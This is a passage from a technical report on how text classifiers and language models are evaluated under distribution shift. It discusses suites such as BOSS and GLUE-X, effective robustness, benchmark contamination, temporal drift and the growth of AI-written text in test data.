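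| IMDB | Film reviews | 229 | 36.67 | 92.69% | None |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 19 | 33.70 | 75.16% | Target |
| SemEval | Tweets | 20 | 24.74 | 49.90% | Target |

DynaSent was the only adversarial set and SemEval the only set of tweets, so there were no alternatives to either. The size of the drop mattered only in choosing between the two film-review datasets, SST and IMDB. SST was chosen because it was much harder than IMDB and slightly less similar to Amazon.

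Yuan and colleagues excluded Yelp because they classed it as product reviews, like Amazon, although most Yelp reviews are about restaurants and other local businesses. If they had treated reviews of local businesses as a separate kind of text, Yelp would have qualified, and the suite would have included a shift that the classifier handled well.

### What else the drops contain

The table gives little evidence that similarity predicts difficulty. IMDB and SST are about equally far from Amazon, but the classifier scored 17.5 points higher on IMDB. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than Yelp is, but it was much harder. The similarity score mostly reflects what the texts are about, so it cannot show whether their sentiment is easy to recognise.

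Text length follows difficulty more closely. The three test sets with large drops average 14 to 20 words per text, and all the others average more than 50. A long review usually contains several signs of the writer's verdict, while a tweet or a single sentence may contain only one. The Amazon classifier may be less accurate on short texts, whatever their subject. Yuan and colleagues could test this by cutting Amazon reviews to one sentence and measuring accuracy again.

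The neutral label is another possible cause. For Amazon it means three stars, and a three-star review often mixes praise with complaints, while a neutral tweet may just report a fact. If so, the label means different things in the source and the target, which is concept shift, and a classifier could be penalised for applying the rule it learned.

The distillation study allows a rough comparison. Its student, trained on SST-2 with two labels, lost only about three points on tweets from the SemEval competitions. The BOSS classifier, trained on Amazon data with three labels, lost 41 points on SemEval tweets. The training data and the models also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the larger drop is due to the neutral label. A researcher could easily test this by running the Amazon classifier on only the positive and negative tweets and letting it choose between those two labels.

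The source score may also be inflated. Yuan and colleagues gave each label 10,000 reviews in the Amazon training set, but the 38,905 reviews in the Amazon test set cannot be split equally among three labels. If the test set kept Amazon's natural mix of ratings, most of its reviews have five stars and are easy to classify. Some of the gap between 90.94% and the other scores would then come from label-prior shift.

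### GLUE-X, a suite built from popular datasets

A suite does not have to select for difficulty. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept GLUE's training data for eight tasks and added 15 shifted test sets, which they describe as "popular datasets" from other domains that use the same labels. For sentiment, a model trains on SST-2 and is then tested on IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart, an Indian shopping site. Yuan and colleagues criticise GLUE-X for choosing datasets by popularity without a systematic protocol.

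The sentiment results support that criticism. ELECTRA-large scored 97.25% on SST-2 and 94.67% on the shifted reviews, a loss of 2.6 points. Yang and colleagues also measured human performance by giving annotators instructions and a few examples from the source data, then asking them to label 1,000 texts from each shifted dataset. The annotators scored 92.36% on sentiment. Seven of the 19 fine-tuned models scored higher, so the sentiment part of the suite can show little further improvement.

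Popular datasets can still be hard. ELECTRA-large scored 92.60% on MRPC, a dataset for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but 69.96% on paraphrase data from Quora and Twitter. The largest drop was in judging whether a sentence is grammatical, on a new test set that Yang and colleagues built from school English exams. The score fell from 74.33 to 37.85, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance. That task accounts for nearly a third of the model's average loss across the eight tasks.

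GLUE-X has one advantage over BOSS, its human baseline. Averaged over all tasks, people scored 87.10% on the source data and 80.14% on the shifted data, while the best model fell from 89.18% to 74.62%. Human scores for three of the eight tasks were still provisional, so the human averages may change. The human loss of about seven points suggests that a large part of the model's 14.6-point loss comes from harder or less consistently labelled texts. Yuan and colleagues report no human baseline for the sentiment sets in BOSS, so the same estimate is not possible there.

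### Selecting tests by the size of the drop

If builders keep the datasets on which a classifier fails, the average drop will be larger in the finished suite than in the pool they started with. In the scores published for BOSS, the Amazon classifier averaged 75.0% across all six of the other sentiment candidates, a loss of 15.9 points, and 57.5% across the three chosen for the suite, a loss of 33.5 points. For toxic language, the average loss was 14.9 points over all seven candidates and 23.8 over the chosen three.

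Both averages depend on what researchers had published, since that determined the pool of candidates, so neither is the "true" loss under shift. But selection more than doubled the average loss for sentiment classifiers, to 33 points, and a developer who expects the same loss in a new product would be relying on that inflated figure.

Other suites select datasets in similar ways. Koh and colleagues omitted several review splits from WILDS because the performance drops were small. For Wild-Time, Yao and colleagues require the drop to be gradual as well as large, which excludes sudden changes. The 20% average drop they report therefore comes from datasets chosen partly because their drops were large.

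For every task except recognising names, BOSS selects its tests based on the failures of one model, T5-large. A fine-tuned T5 with three billion parameters did almost as badly on the sentiment datasets SemEval and SST and only about four points better on DynaSent, so the sentiment failures are not specific to T5-large's size. But comparing T5 with a different kind of model could be unfair to T5, because the tests were selected using T5's failures and not the other model's. Basing the selection on several kinds of model would reduce this bias.

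The other complication is that DynaSent is adversarial. Its creators collected sentences that are naturally hard for classifiers, then had people write new ones with a model in the loop, so that the model's mistakes guided the writing. A low score is therefore partly a result of how the data was made. It shows that the classifier has weaknesses, but not how often an ordinary customer's sentence will trigger them. Three other target sets in BOSS are also adversarial, and GPT-3 generated the texts of two more. Together with DynaSent, these make up six of the suite's 15 targets.

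### Why the builders want hard tests

Yuan and colleagues argue that easy shifts lead researchers to overestimate robustness, and that a benchmark must stay difficult to measure progress for long. Yang and colleagues note that more than 20 single models score above the human baseline on GLUE's leaderboard, which supports the second point.

Hard tests are also statistically better for ranking methods, provided that the difficulty comes from the shift and not from ambiguous labels. Suppose two classifiers score 95% and 95.5% on a test set of 1,000 texts. The difference is five texts, which could easily be chance. If the same classifiers score 50% and 60% on a harder set of the same size, the difference is 100 texts.

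A researcher can reasonably use a selected, difficult suite to find out which of two training methods is better, but a developer who wants to forecast accuracy after launch needs data that resemble what the product will receive, including shifts that turn out to be harmless.

### Do the methods rank the same way?

Yuan and colleagues tested five methods from the robustness literature on BOSS. EDA makes small random edits to the training texts. FreeLB slightly disturbs the network's word representations during training. Focal loss gives more weight to examples that the classifier finds hard, and label smoothing discourages complete certainty. The ensemble method combines models in a way that steers the classifier away from superficial cues. The sentiment results, with the average of the three targets added in the last column, were:

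| Method | Amazon (source) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST | Average of the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.94% | 47.38% | 49.90% | 75.16% | 57.5% |
| EDA | 91.66% | 46.39% | 48.02% | 75.82% | 56.7% |
| FreeLB | 91.39% | 47.94% | 47.88% | 76.66% | 57.5% |
| Focal loss | 91.02% | 46.20% | 50.11% | 76.76% | 57.7% |
| Label smoothing | 90.19% | 47.31% | 46.35% | 76.19% | 56.6% |
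| Ensemble | 50.72% | 41.83% | 54.98% | 63.36% | 53.4% |

FreeLB is the best method on DynaSent, the ensemble on SemEval and focal loss on SST. An ad hoc study that tested only on SST could have reported that four of the five methods improve robustness. One that tested only on SemEval could have reported a five-point gain for the ensemble, which has the worst average. Despite its high SemEval score, the ensemble had barely learned the source task, scoring only 50.72% on Amazon.

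FreeLB did best across the five tasks, beating standard training on nine of the 15 targets. Yuan and colleagues conclude that standard training remains a strong baseline and that no method consistently improves on it. Most methods in Wild-Time likewise scored within about a point of standard training on HuffPost.

Some details make the smaller differences in BOSS hard to trust. SST has 1,067 test sentences, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the largest gain there was 1.6. The comparison reportedly uses T5-base, but the standard-training scores for sentiment match those reported for T5-large to the last digit. For toxic language, the EDA scores are identical to standard training on all four datasets, which looks like a copying error. The standard-training scores for toxic language also differ between two tables that should match, with 57.47% on the adversarial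 set in one and 50.67% in the other. That 6.8-point gap is larger than the biggest gain by any method on toxic language, FreeLB's 6.1 points on the same set.

Errors of this kind do not overturn the conclusion that the five methods fail to give consistent gains. They would make a real and consistent gain harder to see but would be unlikely to hide a large one. They do show that results from a standard suite can be compared only as well as its records allow. Other researchers can rerun BOSS from its published code, which is easier than reconstructing ad hoc tests from a description.

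Yang and colleagues found on natural language inference that training the output layer first and then the whole network did a little better on shifted data than ordinary fine-tuning. Training only the output layer did worse on both source and shifted data. They compared the three approaches with one model on one task, so the small gain may not carry over to other models or tasks.

### Can source accuracy predict target accuracy?

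If accuracy on shifted data follows accuracy on source data, a researcher hardly needs a shifted test to rank classifiers. To check whether it does, Yuan and colleagues trained many versions of their models, varying model size, training steps, the amount of training data and the number of trainable parameters. They plotted source accuracy against target accuracy for each pair of datasets and found three main patterns.

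In the most common pattern, target accuracy rises linearly with source accuracy, but more slowly. All the sentiment and name-recognition pairs follow this pattern, as do most of the toxic-language pairs. For example, if each extra point on the source brought half a point on the target, a classifier that improved from 80% to 90% on the source might go from 50% to 55% on the target. It would be better on both, but the drop from source to target would have grown from 30 points to 35.

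In question answering, target accuracy rises slowly with source accuracy at first, then much faster once source accuracy passes a certain level. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model first learns shortcuts that work only on the source data and acquires more general knowledge later.

The third pattern occurs mainly in natural language inference and is V-shaped. As source accuracy improves, target accuracy falls and then recovers. A likely reason is a shortcut such as checking whether the two sentences share many words. A weak model has not learned the shortcut, a middling one relies on it, and a strong one can classify without it. While target accuracy is falling, choosing the classifier with the best source score means choosing a worse one for the target.

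The points for the adversarial toxic-language set instead form two separate lines, both sloping downwards, so models that did better on the source data did worse on this set. Yang and colleagues found a roughly linear relation on most GLUE-X tasks, but on the paraphrase task MRPC it was weak or negative.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues (2020) introduced a measure for image classifiers that takes this relation into account. Effective robustness is the target accuracy that a model achieves beyond what its source accuracy would predict:

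effective robustness = acc_t − β(acc_s)

acc_s and acc_t are the model's source and target accuracies, and β gives the target accuracy that ordinary models with the same source accuracy usually reach. Researchers normally estimate β by fitting a line to the accuracies of many standard models. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however high its scores are.

In GLUE-X's sentiment results, for example, T5-base and GPT2-large both scored 94.50% on SST-2, so β predicts the same target accuracy for both. On the shifted reviews, T5-base scored 93.52% and GPT2-large 91.60%, so the effective robustness of T5-base is 1.9 points higher, however β is fitted. Part of this difference could be due to chance, because the SST-2 validation set has only 872 sentences, which leaves each source score uncertain by about 0.8 points.

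The measure can rank models differently from other methods. ELECTRA-large had the highest score on the shifted reviews, but it also had the highest source score. A straight line fitted to all 19 models predicts a shifted-review score of 95.6% for it, about a point more than it achieved. Its high score on shifted reviews can therefore be explained by its being a better sentiment classifier.

PDR can mislead in the other direction. ELECTRA-base fell from 91.51% to 90.41%, a PDR of 1.2, and ELECTRA-large from 97.25% to 94.67%, a PDR of 2.7. A developer should still prefer ELECTRA-large, because its accuracy on the shifted reviews is 4.3 points higher. PDR and effective robustness help explain how a model responds to a shift, but target accuracy measures the performance users get.

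Effective robustness also depends on the fitted line, which changes with the choice of models and test set. The measure works best when the relation is a straight line, as is common. If the relation is V-shaped, β has to follow the V, because a straight fit would make some models look more or less robust than they are. The adversarial toxic-language set has two separate lines, so no single β describes the expected performance.

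In BOSS, source and target accuracy moved together for most of the robustness methods on sentiment. Label smoothing lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on the source and 0.9 on the targets, while focal loss raised it by 0.1 and 0.2. Changes this small are not evidence that either method improves effective robustness.

### Choosing between them

A suite's overall average needs a breakdown by test set because it can hide large differences, such as the small loss on sentiment and the large loss on grammar in GLUE-X. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) measures a similar problem inside single benchmarks. It groups questions that a model responds to in similar ways, then computes how evenly the model's performance spreads across the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. On benchmarks with low values, a few large groups can dominate the average. Removing near-duplicate questions often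 changed accuracy significantly on the medical benchmark PubMedQA, but much less on the yes-or-no benchmark BoolQ. The paper studies language models on multiple-choice tests, but its advice to report evenness next to the average would suit shift suites too.

A fixed suite also invites overfitting. If many teams try many methods on the same public targets and publish the winners, some will have won by chance or because their settings were tuned to those targets. Yang and colleagues guard against this by choosing each model's settings on source data only, and other users of a suite should do the same. Researchers running an ad hoc study can similarly try several test sets and report only the favourable ones. Naming the test sets beforehand would prevent this.

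For a team with its own product, the most informative test is often an ad hoc one built from its own records, such as last month's requests, newly labeled. The team can also use a standard suite to check whether a new training method is worth trying. If the method helps on the suite but not on the team's own data, the team should trust the result on its own data, as long as the sample is large enough to show a difference.

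| Consideration | Standard suite | Ad hoc test |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Scores from different papers can be compared if the models, splits and label rules match | Datasets with the same name may differ, as with the SST-to-Yelp results, which range from a gain of 6.5 points to a loss of 8.8 |
| Realism | Varies by suite. Wild-Time uses real dates, while six of the 15 targets in BOSS are adversarial or machine-generated | Can be high with real records from the intended use, but a convenient public pair may be easier than the source |
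| Fit to one's own data | Often poor, since the builders chose the tasks and labels for general research | Good if the team samples its own texts, and no better than a suite if it borrows public ones |
| Ageing | The files stay fixed while language changes, models reach the ceiling and owners withdraw data | The team can refresh the test at any time, but new scores are then not comparable with old ones |
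| Overfitting to the suite | Grows as more teams tune methods on the same targets | Less likely through shared use, but researchers can pick test sets that favour their own method |

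## What do these benchmarks measure when the classifier is a large language model?

The drop in a fine-tuned classifier's score from source to target shows how much it depends on the data it learned from. A prompted large language model has no training set for the task, so a lower score on the target shows only that the target is harder for it. Some of the benchmarks are useful for these models, but few measure robustness to a shift.

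### What happens to source and target

A researcher who fine-tunes BERT on HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2015 has a list of every labelled headline that shaped the classifier. A large language model can be prompted with only the category names and the headline to classify, so it relies on what it learned about news from its pretraining text. Developers gather that text largely from the web, and it may include HuffPost articles from before and after the 2015 cut-off. BERT's pretraining text probably also covered some events after 2015, but the fine-tuned classifier learned which headlines go in which category only from those 2012 to 2015 headlines.

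With a large language model, a user can add a withheld category to the prompt, so which classes are unknown depends on the labels listed there. A benchmark can still test whether the model flags texts that fit none of those labels, but the result is specific to that list.

The wording of the labels also matters when the model reads them. Renaming "Tech" to "Technology" may change its answers, but has no effect on a fine-tuned network, which treats each category as a numbered output. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews a study of two small models that choose between options supplied by the user. Changing the yes/no names of the options flipped one model's answers 76.9% of the time and the other's 19.5%.

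### The comparison in BOSS

When Yuan and colleagues published the BOSS suite in 2023, they also tested prompted models on it. Some prompts contained only instructions. Others added labelled examples, either from the source dataset or from the target's own training data. These are the accuracies on sentiment, next to those of T5 fine-tuned on 30,000 Amazon reviews:

| Model | What it received | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval | SST |
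|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Fine-tuning on Amazon | 90.94% | 47.38% | 49.90% | 75.16% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Instructions only | 85.63% | 74.46% | 68.33% | 77.04% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Amazon examples | 87.75% | 77.18% | 65.26% | 75.07% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Target examples | – | 79.10% | 66.79% | 74.95% |
| text-davinci-003 | Instructions only | 82.92% | 70.09% | 66.86% | 77.13% |
| text-davinci-003 | Amazon examples | 84.60% | 74.88% | 68.88% | 77.23% |
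| text-davinci-003 | Target examples | – | 75.74% | 65.14% | 73.95% |
| LLaMA-7B | Amazon examples | 84.30% | 55.19% | 42.66% | 59.14% |

The fine-tuned model scored higher than the two OpenAI models on Amazon, but much lower on DynaSent and SemEval. The pattern was similar but weaker on the other tasks. With source examples in its prompt, text-davinci-003 scored below the fine-tuned models on all five source datasets and above them on nine of the 15 targets. The fine-tuned models scored higher on all three targets for recognising names.

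Yuan and colleagues chose most of the target datasets partly because T5 did poorly on them, which favoured the prompted models. They report no prompted scores on IMDB or Yelp, where the fine-tuned T5 was about 90% accurate.

The prompted scores also suggest how much harder the targets are for any model. With instructions only, gpt-3.5-turbo averaged 73.3% on the three targets, 12.4 points below its Amazon score, and text-davinci-003 lost 11.6 points. Neither used Amazon as its source dataset. If Amazon had no special advantage for these models, roughly a third of T5's 33.5-point loss came from harder texts. The share would be smaller if their pretraining text included Amazon reviews with their star ratings.

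The examples in a prompt are the closest thing a prompted model has to source data, and replacing them is a small version of the test-to-test comparison. Replacing Amazon examples with target examples raised gpt-3.5-turbo's average on the three targets by 1.1 points and lowered text-davinci-003's by 2.1. A mismatch between the examples and the test texts made little difference for these models.

A model can seem to do well on a source dataset without classifying anything. On Civil Comments, the source for toxic language, LLaMA-7B with examples scored 89.70%, more than any other model, but it scored only 20.17% on the adversarial target. T0-3B scored 10.60% and 80.92% on the same two datasets. On each dataset, the two models' scores add up to about 100%, as they would if LLaMA answered "not toxic" and T0 answered "toxic" almost every time.

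Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of their datasets are really out-of-distribution for a large language model. They consider only a shift in time confirmed, and that requires test data released after the model's pretraining data ends.

### Benchmarks with no source

Some newer benchmarks leave out the source altogether. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, compares 38 models on 22 English datasets in a zero-shot setting, with no labelled examples. The datasets include AG News, Amazon and Yelp reviews, Banking77 and MASSIVE. The models belong to four families:

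- An NLI cross-encoder judges whether the text implies a sentence about each label.
- An embedding model picks the label whose description has the embedding closest to that of the text.
- A reranker, a type of model built for search engines, scores how relevant each label description is to the text.
- A large language model treats the labels as options in a multiple-choice question, and the prediction is the option it gives the highest probability.

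The table shows macro-F1 for the best model in each family. The last column is the plain average of the four task scores.

| Family | Best model | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All 22 datasets | Four tasks, equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Language model | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
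| Embedding model | gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| NLI cross-encoder | deberta-v3-large-nli-triplet | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The language model's lead over the embedding model depends on the mix of datasets. Half of the 22 datasets count as topic classification, the task on which language models do best, and the lead disappears when the four tasks are weighted equally. The "topic" category is also loose, since six of its 11 datasets are for detecting toxic, offensive or sexual text and one concerns factual consistency. AG News is the only news dataset.

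Aarab tested language models of up to 12 billion parameters, because the benchmark is meant for systems that must respond quickly. The scores therefore don't show how well the largest models of 2026 would do. They are also of little use for measuring the effect of distribution shift. If a model scores 0.92 on sentiment and 0.49 on emotion, the 0.43 gap is not a loss caused by shift, because the model did not learn either task from the other.

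Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 small models with up to 9 billion parameters. Mean accuracy was 46.8% on CLINC-150, 38.8% on Banking77 and 43.2% on MASSIVE. These averages include some very weak models, and the scoring was strict. An answer counted only if it matched the label's name after minor clean-up, so a paraphrase of the correct label was marked wrong.

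Some errors come from the label schemes. For 21 of the 41 models, the most common mistake on MASSIVE was to label a request to play music as a question about music. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguity in the labels. A fine-tuned classifier can learn the distinction from its training examples, but a zero-shot model has to guess it from two short label names.

The largest models do much better on at least one intent task. In *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, Weisser and Lukassen (2026) tested models including GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 317 pairs of a chatbot message and a company. The models had to decide whether the customer means to leave that company. The correct answer for a message can depend on the company, since "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" is a loss for Swisscom and a gain for Salt. The prompt resolves this concept shift by naming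 the company.

The best language model reached an F1 of about 0.95. When the corpus appeared in 2018, its creators ran a classic source-to-target test by training a neural network on social-media posts and applying it to the chatbot messages without retraining. Its F1 on the English messages was 0.82 to 0.84. The prompted models did better without any source data, but the test set is small and has been on GitHub long enough that it may be in their pretraining data.

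### Contamination

Contamination means that test examples were in a model's training data. It can make a model look robust, because a model trained on the target texts may do as well on them as on any others. There are several ways to test for contamination, but most have problems with short texts.

The direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test texts, which requires access to that data. According to *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023), some developers look for exact matches, ignoring capitals and punctuation, while GPT-3's developers looked for any shared run of 13 words. In such checks for FLAN, a Google language model, at least half of the test examples were found to be contaminated in 7 of 26 datasets.

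Most of the texts in this report are shorter than 13 words. HuffPost headlines average about ten words, CLINC-150 requests eight and MASSIVE requests seven. The search therefore has to compare whole texts, and a match proves little, because many people have typed a request to set an alarm for seven. It matters more whether the label appeared with the text. The original web pages often include it, since HuffPost articles normally appear under their section name and Amazon reviews beside their star rating. A model could therefore have learned the answers without seeing the benchmark's files.

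Another method removes the suspect examples and compares the score on the rest with the full score. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, found that most of these differences were close to zero. On one word-prediction test with a lot of real contamination, the two scores were within 0.5% of each other. The method's main weakness, also noted in the paper, is that the remaining examples may be easier, which could hide a gain from memorising the others.

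People without access to a model's training data can check for contamination by asking the model to recite a dataset. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) shows ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and a third model reproducing the opening lines of CoNLL-2003, a dataset for recognising names, which users had uploaded to GitHub several times. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) checked this kind of test by deliberately training GPT-3.5 on part of AG News, a news classification dataset, and the model then reproduced some of the training items exactly. Recitation is strong evidence of contamination, but failure to recite is only weak evidence against it, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it.

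Contamination can also come from training on the task itself. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (October 2026), Rafe and Das checked which open models had been trained on the paper's test tasks, wherever the training data were public. They added a second intent dataset and an emotion dataset because different models had already been trained on each. BTZSC excludes models whose documentation lists its datasets as training data, but Aarab accepts that undocumented overlap may remain.

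### What a dated corpus can still test

*Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, published in November 2026, still trains on HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tests on those from 2016 to 2018. This is a reasonable test of how well a classifier trained on old headlines handles later ones, but it cannot show how well a current language model handles text written after its training, because the model's pretraining text covers both periods. Even the full HuffPost archive and Wild-Time's paper titles end in 2022, before the August 2024 training cut-off of Gemma 3, an older open model from Google.

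A test of drift in a current model needs texts from after its cut-off, and it also needs:

- Similar texts from before the cut-off, from the same publisher and with the same labelling rules, as a baseline.
- The date when each text first appeared, not the date of its last update, which Wild-Time uses for its paper titles.
- Labels assigned by people under fixed rules, so that a reorganised website does not count as a shift.
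- Enough texts. With 1,000 per period and an accuracy of about 80%, a difference below about 3.5 points could be chance.
- No web access for the model during the test.

A lower score after the cut-off could still mean that the new texts are harder. A second model with a later cut-off helps to separate the two explanations. If O₁ and O₂ are the older model's accuracies before and after its own cut-off, and N₁ and N₂ are the newer model's accuracies on the same two sets of texts, the loss due to age is approximately

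(O₁ − O₂) − (N₁ − N₂)

In an invented example, the older model falls from 82% to 74% and the newer one from 85% to 81%. The newer model's four-point loss is attributed to harder texts, so four points of the older model's eight-point loss are attributed to its age. This assumes that the two models would otherwise respond alike to the harder texts. The estimated effect of age is too high if the newer model's pretraining data contained the new texts with their labels, so the builder should keep the labels private. Cut-off dates are also approximate, because a model's knowledge can end at different times for different kinds of sources.

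Fresh data also expire. Once a builder publishes a test set, the next generation of models may train on it.

### Evaluation as forecasting

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran a cleaner version of this experiment. They trained a separate small language model on each year of web text, using three large pretraining corpora that begin in 2013. If L(s, t) is the error on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

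ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This applies the test-to-test comparison to pretraining. Excess loss grew steadily with the gap between the training year and the test year, and it was larger when models were tested on data from after their training year than on data from before it.

In the pretraining corpora, document length, vocabulary and subject matter all moved further from their 2013 values nearly every year. By one measure, the drift within a single corpus was as large as the distance between two corpora. Part of the drift came from how the text was collected, as it did in the HuffPost archive. Subject matter changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three corpora, began to cover many more websites.

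Thomas and colleagues then treat a model's benchmark scores as a time series and try to predict the next score. Pooling all the test data, as is usual, amounts to predicting the average of past scores, (y₁ + … + y_{t−1}) / (t − 1). A simpler rule, called persistence, predicts the latest score, y_{t−1}. Across 12 dated datasets and 19 versions of open models, the average yearly error was 3.1 points for pooling, 2.0 for persistence and 1.9 for Chronos-2, a forecasting model.

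An improvement of one point can change which model a team picks. On Wild-Time's paper titles, choosing by pooled score would have selected Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on was the best model in ten of them. Across all the datasets, using yearly forecasts roughly halved the number of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

GPT-5.6 scored lower on later data in a citation task and higher on later data in a news question-answering task, although the model was the same throughout. Either the texts had changed or the model's pretraining covered some years better than others, so such changes in score over time are not evidence that a model has deteriorated. A team that only wants to know next year's accuracy can rely on recent tests without knowing the cause, but a team deciding whether to replace its model needs to know it.

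In the paper-title data, old labels can also cause errors for a prompted model. The subject categories have changed since Wild-Time's release, and Thomas and colleagues had to restore three old codes to match its answers. The change wouldn't affect a fine-tuned classifier, which learned the codes as numbered outputs, but a prompted model may have learned the current codes better than the old ones.

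### AI-written reviews and headlines

Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on the two corpora that extend past 2022. The estimated share of AI-written text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. The frequency of phrases typical of chatbots, such as "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. The trend is more reliable than any exact share, because detectors make mistakes and people have begun to adopt chatbots' vocabulary.

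New benchmarks built from web text will contain a growing amount of AI writing, which may drift differently from human writing. Cao, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, followed 412 writers over several years, including 117 HuffPost journalists from 2012 to 2022. For each document, they had three language models write a counterpart with the same topic, keywords and length, then measured how far each writer's average text moved in meaning from year to year.

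The human writing changed more in meaning than the matching AI text in 75% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, but the AI text changed more in word choice in 67% to 80% of cases. A benchmark of AI-written headlines might therefore show little loss over time for a classifier that captures meaning, but a large shift on a measure based on shared vocabulary, such as the familiarity score of Alkhalifa and colleagues.

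The design makes AI writing look more stable over time than it really is, because the same three models wrote the texts for every year. Newsrooms and reviewers switch to newer models, and each switch could change the style of many texts at once. A benchmark might then show little change for several years, followed by a sudden jump.

For reviews, the larger risk is probably that AI-written text makes the test set easier. Someone who asks a chatbot for a five-star review will usually get clear and consistent praise, which is easy to classify. Suppose a classifier is right on 75% of human reviews and 90% of AI-written ones (invented figures). If the AI share of the test set grows from 10% to 50%, accuracy rises from 76.5% to 82.5%, although the classifier is no better on either kind. This effect could also hide a drop in accuracy on human reviews. Reviewers who use the same chatbot would also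 write more alike, which would shrink the differences between reviewers that the Amazon task in WILDS measures.

Benchmark builders can reduce these problems by recording how they obtained each text and by including some test texts that people are known to have written themselves. They can then report accuracy on those texts separately.

### When a small classifier still matters

Cost used to be a strong argument for a small fine-tuned classifier, but it is now weaker. Since September 2026, companies have sold typed decision models, which read a text with a question and a list of possible answers and return a probability for each answer instead of writing a reply. The first was TypeSafe's Jev, which costs US$16 per million short requests according to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026). Weisser and Lukassen found that the six best of these models matched the best prompted language model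 on churn, at no more than a fourteenth of the cost per decision.

Small classifiers are still faster. The large language models in the churn study typically took 0.26 to 0.60 seconds per decision. A small model fine-tuned on Portuguese requests from MASSIVE took 11.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the requests did not have to leave the company's own machines.

Song, Naseem and Yuan (2026) found in *DeepOpen* that when a model reads all 150 CLINC-150 labels along with each request, the list leaves less space for the request, and some labels were cut off. They replaced the list with a fixed output layer. Four such classifiers combined scored 98.0% on the in-scope CLINC-150 requests, and a single one scored 94.1% on Banking77. The Banking77 figure is the best of three runs, chosen after testing, but the average was only 0.1 points lower.

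Fine-tuning also helps when a label's name doesn't convey the rules for applying it. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) tested models on detecting a particular way of framing news stories. Fine-tuning raised the F1 of a model with 8 billion parameters from 0.33 to 0.57, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.45 with no training examples. In *VRLLM* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did much better than older models on a company's private transaction records but still could not replace task-specific training. Those records aren't news or reviews, but they are private, so contamination is unlikely to have affected the scores.

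A fine-tuned model's advantage can depend on the test data resembling its training data. On the Portuguese requests, the fine-tuned model beat Jev by 2.6 points. When the researchers deleted the request and left only the answer options, it still answered up to 44% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. They conclude that its advantage came from knowing which intents are common rather than from understanding the requests better. A change in what users ask for (label-prior shift) could remove that advantage. The classic test, which trains on a source and tests on a different target, would reveal this, so it remains necessary for any classifier with its own training set.

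The two kinds of model can also work together. Weisser and Lukassen describe an earlier study in which a small classifier handled the requests it was confident about and passed the rest to a large language model. The combination came within about 2% of the large model's accuracy with half the delay. This approach works only if the small classifier's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong, but that confidence is least reliable on new topics and intents.
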